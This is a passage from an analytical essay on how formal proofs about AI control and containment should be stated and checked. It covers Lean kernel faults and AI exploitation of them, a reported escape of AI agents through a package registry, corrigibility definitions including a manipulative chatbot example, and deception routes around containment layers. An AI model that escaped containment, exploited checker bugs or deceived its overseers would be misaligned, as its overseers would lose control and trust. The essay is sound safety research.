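With the axioms as printed, only an AI that is indifferent between all outcomes, including catastrophes, counts as aligned. If we correct the continuity axiom and leave the rest unchanged, an AI that prefers human extinction counts as aligned with people who prefer to survive.

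The axiom about reward models is false as well as unproved. The code lets anyone define a reward model that agrees with one recorded comparison and makes no others. The axiom implies that this model can compare every pair of lotteries, which contradicts its definition. Lean can prove anything from a contradiction, including that every AI is safe. If the code instead required each model to rank lotteries by average utility, the axiom would be unnecessary, because a ranking by numbers is always complete and consistent.

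Li's formalisation therefore establishes nothing about AI safety. Correcting these errors would give a sound theorem of decision theory, but naming a condition `safetyConstraint` would still not make any system safe. The kernel checks how definitions fit together, not whether they match their names.

### Faults in the kernel

The kernel is a program and can have faults. Kang and Kim report four that Lean's developers fixed in 2026, all found with the help of OpenAI's models. The release notes *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* and *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* in the Lean Language Reference describe those four and a fifth. Each of the five faults could allow a proof of a false statement. The notes also mention "comparator", the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest, and two independent checkers, nanoda and lean4lean.

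| Fixed | Fault | What would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | a malicious program running alongside the kernel could trick it | comparator |
| 28 July | certain type definitions bypassed a check | nanoda, unless the proof also exploited a fault in nanoda |
| 14 September | the result of a comparison depended on which comparisons came before | nanoda |
| 14 September | the kernel skipped a check on some unusual terms | probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
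| 14 September | a counter in memory overflowed | any kernel not built on Lean's own runtime |

The July faults were demonstrated publicly on 25 July, when somebody published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. According to Openwall (2026), a computer security site, another programmer traced it to the kernel fault three days later. De Moura expected more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

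The three September faults need a deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician is unlikely to trigger them by honest mistake. They matter more when a gatekeeper admits an AI's programs only with safety proofs, because the AI that the proofs are meant to constrain may also have written them.

Kang and Kim describe three remedies for faults in a proof checker's kernel: checking each proof again with an independent checker, proving the kernel correct, and keeping it small enough for people to inspect. Independent checkers help most when they share no code or faults. Even then, a determined author can look for a separate fault in each, as the Collatz case showed.

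Even if a kernel has no bugs, its results depend on the theory it implements. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) proves that, for a large class of statements about whole numbers and sets of them, Lean's theory proves exactly what standard set theory does with some additional assumptions about very large infinite sets. This class includes claims that a program never violates a requirement. Kang and Kim show that a proof of such a claim can be trusted as long as the theory is consistent. If the program did violate the requirement, the theory could also prove the violation from a record of the run, and would therefore be inconsistent. No consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, so consistency remains an assumption, but it is the same assumption for every proof in Lean.

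### Does the model fit the system?

A valid safety proof about an AI system can also fail in practice because it describes the system wrongly, a problem pure mathematics does not have. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They escaped through the environment's package registry, a service for downloading software. Kang and Kim explain that the testers treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A proof that nothing could escape from the environment as the testers understood it would have been valid, but it would not have prevented the escape.

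So anyone who reads a formal proof about AI control has three separate questions to answer. The containment theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues shows how the answers can differ:

| Question | How to answer it | Answer for the containment theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proof valid? | run the kernel and independent checkers | yes, if running the simulated program harms nobody |
| Does the formal statement say what the prose says? | read every definition the statement uses | only in part: the theorem rules out sorting all runs exactly, while the title rules out containment |
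| Does the model fit the system? | inspect and test the real system | not if the system has a time limit or a monitor that can interrupt it |

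## What would a standard for these claims have to contain?

No standards body, journal or research community has adopted a standard for claims about controlling AI. The proposal below is based on the faults in the results discussed so far and on existing projects with related aims.

Most of those projects concern proofs that a system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) asks developers for a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a probability bound that others can check. The paper compares AI to bridges: about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*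 (2025) includes this kind of safety work among its priorities.

Safety engineers have an older format, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a common definition: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain formally introduced safety cases in 1965 for its nuclear industry.

These formats fit impossibility results only in part, because a safety case is about one system, while an impossibility result covers every controller of some kind. But both need an exact claim, explicit assumptions and a reason to think that the mathematics describes the real world. A standard for control claims could have six components:

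1. A seven-part statement of the claim.
2. Definitions from a small shared library.
3. Named assumptions that readers can switch off one at a time.
4. An example in which all the assumptions hold.
5. Proved translations between models, wherever an author compares results.
6. A separate argument that the model fits a real system, if the author draws conclusions about one.

Authors should put the seven-part statement in the abstract, where readers of the title will see it, and label the claim as proved, measured or conjectured.

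### A library of definitions

"Control" would need several entries in the library, because no single definition suits every purpose. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, provide good models for such entries. They study an AI that a person may ask to shut down, such as a chatbot trained to keep its user talking. They call it "shutdown instructable" if three conditions hold:

- Obedience: the system shuts down whenever the person asks.
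- Vigilance: the person asks whenever, given what they know, they can expect shutting down to be better for them than letting the system continue.
- Caution: shutting the system down is, on average, no worse for the person than a neutral outcome.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system that meets all three conditions benefits the person, or at least does no harm on average. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, the person asks the system to shut down and it obeys. The person can therefore expect to do at least as well as if they always shut the system down, and caution ensures that shutting it down is not harmful. Without caution, a system could make itself so indispensable that nobody would want to switch it off.

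They also define "shutdown alignment", which requires the system to shut down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. They prove that every shutdown instructable system is shutdown aligned, but the reverse is false. One chatbot in their example manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, yet still shuts down whenever it should. People would disagree about whether the user controls this chatbot, but they can agree on which definition it meets.

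*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly divides corrigibility into separate conditions. These include shutting down when asked, having no incentive to prevent shutdown, and having no incentive to shut itself down. Separating them matters for impossibility results because a proof that no system can meet every condition would leave open whether a system can shut down when asked.

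Researchers in other fields are already building libraries of this kind in Lean. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) pairs each type of safety certificate with a theorem that states exactly when it guarantees stability or keeps a system within a set of states. Its versions include cases that textbook definitions often omit. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a library for research on economics and computation that grows one paper at a time. An AI agent translates each paper's definitions and theorems into Lean, then moves those that other papers are likely to need into the shared library. A library for AI control could grow the same way, without a committee having to choose all the definitions in advance.

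### Assumptions with switches

Fischer and colleagues' theorem on distributed consensus was useful to engineers because they could see what became possible when they dropped each assumption. Pérez-Acle does something similar for gatekeepers that judge programs, by matching methods already in use to the condition that each one relaxes:

| Method | Condition it relaxes |
|---|---|
| Ethereum's "gas" budget, which limits the computation in each transaction | programs may run for any length of time |
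| A monitor that intercepts forbidden operations | the controller judges a program without changing its run |
| A trusted AI model that checks or rewrites an untrusted model's code | the controller must judge the original program |
| A trained model that predicts whether code is safe | the controller is never wrong |

A list of switches can itself be wrong. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* says that every practical way around its theorems gives up exactly one of three things: the generality of the system or of the properties monitored, a limit on how long verification takes, or an exact guarantee. "Exactly one" is too strong, since a designer can restrict an agent to short plans and also accept a small error rate. The paper argues more convincingly that using one AI to supervise another gives up none of these things in the supervised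 agent, so the unanswered question moves to the supervisor.

Authors should also give an example in which all their assumptions hold, to rule out contradictions among them that a proof checker does not detect. The example need not be realistic. Carey and Everitt use a chatbot that never manipulates its user and always obeys.

A careful author would add a second example for each assumption, in which that assumption fails, the others hold, and control succeeds. In the two-state system, giving the blind controller a sensor is one such example. If nobody can find one, the assumption may be unnecessary, and the theorem may be stronger than its author realised.

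### Matching the model to the system

Dalrymple and colleagues want designers to connect detailed and simple models through "sound abstractions". A simple model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one if it allows everything the detailed one can do. Suppose a simple model of a lift records only which floor it is on, while a detailed model records its position in millimetres. If the simple model allows every move the detailed one does, and the lift never goes past the top floor in the simple model, then it never does in the detailed model either. The simple model may also allow moves that the detailed one doesn't, so if the lift goes past the top floor in the simple model, that may be a false alarm.

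For this reason, safety proofs and impossibility proofs need opposite kinds of model. In a safety proof, the model must include everything the real system can do. In an impossibility proof, the real system must be able to do whatever defeats the controllers in the model, and those controllers must be at least as capable as the real ones. For example, the program that adds and subtracts even numbers never reaches 7 on a machine with unlimited memory, so it never does on a laptop. The containment theorem also assumes unlimited memory, but its proof uses some computations that the laptop cannot run, so the result does not carry over.

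A safety proof also depends on the proof checker, the theory behind it and the definitions. As Kang and Kim point out, mathematicians depend on these too, and rarely re-examine them for each theorem. But nobody can take the match between the model and the system for granted, because an attacker will look for any difference.

A standard should therefore require a separate document about the match, much like a safety case. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show what one could contain. Their example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developers train it through debates in which a second AI looks for flaws in its answers. They then have to defend four claims:

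- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible strategies.
- Debaters that play this well make mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
- Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

A theorem could support the claim about mistakes, but the other three also need evidence about a particular system and the setting where it operates. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, partly because nobody knows how to show that a model is not deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward.

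For an impossibility result, the document would have to show that the obstacle is present in the real system. Pérez-Acle offers three questions for checking this with his own theorems. Can the agent submit programs that express any computation and run without a time limit? Does the rule concern what a program visibly does rather than its text? Must every verdict come with evidence that a machine can check? If an agent's programs must stop within ten minutes, for example, only his theorem about time limits applies.

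Small errors in a model can add up. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1 percent and 1,000 steps, the proof guarantees only about a 37 percent chance of safety.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI needs a model that is good enough for one successful plan, while a safety proof needs a model that covers every plan the AI might try. They also reply, more convincingly, that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

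### Six test cases

A definition of control can be exact and still be bad, so before the library accepts one, its authors should test it on familiar cases where most people agree on the answer.

| Case | What a sensible definition implies | A definition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | it controls the room within the heater's limits, but not with the windows open in a hard frost | control means being able to reach every temperature |
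| Tic-tac-toe program | people can control it completely | control means that it fulfils every order anyone can phrase |
| Fixed feed-forward network, which passes each input through its layers once | people can in principle check every output, though it may take too long | control requires a checker that works for all programs |
| Agent running in a loop | harm can build up over many steps | control means that each step is acceptable by itself |
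| Self-modifying program | control may or may not survive a change to the code | control means that the first version is safe |
| Human employee | the employer has partial control | control means foreseeing every action |

The tic-tac-toe program is the easiest case. The board has nine squares with three possible contents each, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, and a person with a computer can check what the program does in all of them.

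The employee is the hardest case. Under some consistent definitions, no employer controls any employee, but then "AI is uncontrollable" would not distinguish AI from human employees. Obedience alone is too weak a definition, because an employee may follow every instruction while hiding facts that would have led the manager to give different ones. Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition addresses such concealment. They also treat instructability as a joint property of the system and the person, so whether a system passes may depend on how attentive its manager is.

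The six tests can expose a bad definition, but several definitions may pass all of them, and the tests can't determine which of those an author should use.

### Which base model?

Every definition also needs a base model, the kind of mathematical object that represents the controlled system. There are four main candidates:

| Base model | What it expresses well | What authors have to add |
|---|---|---|
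| Programs | unlimited running time, self-reference, self-modification | goals, physical wear, a controller that sees only part of the system |
| Event systems | which actions a controller can see and block | gradual change, probabilities, reasons for acting |
| Dynamical systems | feedback, noise, the size of an error | program code, self-reference, strategic behaviour |
| Games with hidden information | goals, beliefs, deception, opponents | limits on computation, the way the players work inside |

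No candidate suits all six test cases. A dynamical system is the natural model for a thermostat, a program for software that rewrites itself, and a game for an employee who may have private plans. An event system suits an agent in a loop if the requirement concerns its use of tools. A dynamical system can also represent some kinds of change in the AI itself, as when Amo Alonso and Pavone treat retraining as slow feedback on a model's parameters.

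Programs are a natural candidate for a common base because they can simulate any finite game or event system, but a simulation can reproduce a system's behaviour and still change the control problem. Suppose we write the two-state system as a program, with the starting state stored in its code. Results about programs usually let the controller read the code, so the controller would no longer be blind. A correct translation has to preserve all seven parts of the claim, including what the controller knows.

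By this test, Nayebi has not yet shown that the off-switch game is a special case of his agreement framework, because his agents cannot disable a switch.

### One base or several?

The largest current effort to build a common foundation comes from ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Ammann warns in *Safeguarded AI* that fixing on any one existing modelling language "would prematurely cap the scope of potential applications". The programme instead aims for a foundation that lets people express and combine many languages, including differential equations, random processes and models of discrete events. It seeks that foundation in category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of data, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which became the basis for the database language SQL.

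The specialists have not settled on a foundation yet. The web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, on subjects including event structures, Petri nets, probabilistic programs, several kinds of category theory and a learning-theoretic approach to AI safety. The intended result is a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. The programme has £59 million in funding and is due to end in 2027.

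A common base would require fewer translations. Connecting each of the four candidates directly to every other would take six links, many of which would need a separate proof in each direction. Connecting each candidate to a common base would take only four. But researchers couldn't make any comparisons until the base existed, and a mistake in it would affect all of them. With separate bases, two researchers can connect two results now without connecting the rest.

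A sensible standard would start with several bases and a small part that they all share. That part could list the system's visible events and note who can cause, block and see each one. A program's network requests, a language model's tool calls and an employee's emails would all fit. Each author could then use any model for what happens inside the system. Results about gradual change or private beliefs would still need their own translations, but many proposals for controlling AI agents concern visible actions. Cremers and Hibbard also had to specify who controls each action when they built the first formal model in distributed computing. If ARIA's foundation succeeds, researchers could translate the separate bases into it later.

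### "A superintelligence cannot be contained"

In the standard form, this sentence becomes several claims. One version has a proof and another is open:

| Part | Proved version | Open version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | one AI that carries out any program it receives, with every possible input | agents that outperform every human expert at a fixed list of tasks, and that their developers trained to escape |
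| Powers | allow a run, or keep it waiting | choose which requests the agent can make, block requests, switch it off |
| Information | the AI's complete code and its input | the agent's parameters and all its requests |
| Requirement | never perform a certain forbidden action | gain no access to outside computers by any route, while repairing half of a given set of software faults |
| Standard of success | allow every harmless run and no harmful one | 99.9 percent probability over one year |
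| Resources | unlimited time and memory | no more computing power than the agent has |
| Order of quantifiers | each controller fails on some input | one agent defeats every controller |

In the proved version, the AI receives a program to run called HaltHarm, by Alfonseca and colleagues, which does harm only if a simulated machine stops. The proof assumes that the AI has no limits on time or memory, that the simulation itself harms nobody, and that the programs the AI runs can include the forbidden action.

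An ordinary interpreter, the software that runs programs in a language such as Python, would meet these assumptions if it had unlimited memory and the forbidden action were deleting all files. The interpreter has no intelligence, so the obstacle does not come from intelligence. The theorem covers a superintelligence only if it too would run any program it received.

Nobody has proved or refuted the open version. It is harder to prove because a single agent has to defeat every controller, including one its developers designed specifically for it. Its numbers are only examples, and changing any of them produces a different claim. People who disagree about containment could begin by checking whether they have the same numbers in mind.

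*Containment Verification* (2026) proposes a method that might help refute the open version. It puts a verified layer of ordinary software between the AI and the world, and the AI can act only through a short list of requests. If the list allows only reading a file and suggesting a change, the AI cannot request a connection to another server. The guarantee holds whatever the AI's goals are, but it depends on how narrow the list is. If one item lets the AI run any command, the layer guarantees little more than that item does on its own.

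The guarantee also requires the formal specification to match the software that runs. According to *Containment Verification*, this match does not weaken as AI models become more capable, which is true because better AI does not alter the layer's code. But a more capable agent is more likely to find any existing mismatch, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped through a package registry in July 2026. The method does not cover persuasion or deception. An agent could use a permitted request to suggest a repair with a hidden flaw, and a person might install it on an outside computer.

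### Objections to a standard

A standard might fix the wrong definitions. Fox quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell's remark that everything precise is "so remote from everything that we normally think" that it can't be what we meant. In computer security, for example, researchers took six years to correct the accepted test of which policies a monitor can enforce. The library should therefore keep rival definitions side by side, give each one a version number and record which implies which. It should also apply only to how people state claims, not to whether a product is safe to sell. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, because a definition becomes harder to replace once many proofs use it. AI systems that write Lean could now redo many of those proofs with little effort, though people would still have to read the new statements.

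A standard might also exclude arguments that are hard to formalise. Landry and Ellen's argument about self-sufficient machinery would fail most of the requirements, yet it describes a mechanism that engineers may need to consider. The best answer is to accept incomplete entries, in which an author could label a claim as a conjecture, mark the missing parts and describe the mechanism in ordinary language. Landry and Ellen's entry would then show that their fifth premise has no unit of measurement, giving other researchers a specific problem to work on.

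This answer does not help with informal arguments that are mainly about dangers nobody has thought to include in a model, because no entry can list those dangers. If journals or funders began to treat incomplete entries as worthless, research would move towards dangers that are easy to formalise, whether or not they are the most serious. This harm would depend more on how institutions use the standard than on what it contains.

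The most serious objection is that a standard could make irrelevant theorems look more trustworthy. Li, for example, presented a formalisation of utility theory as a source of "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes", although every system satisfies the safety condition in its code. Requiring examples would help, because an author who had to describe a system that violates this condition would discover that none exists. Papers without an argument about a real system should also carry a plain label in the abstract, such as "We make no claim about any deployed AI."

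The Max Planck Society described the containment theorem correctly in its press release but ruled out control of any kind in the title. A standard for labeling claims in research papers would not have changed that title, but it would have given journalists one agreed statement to check the title against.
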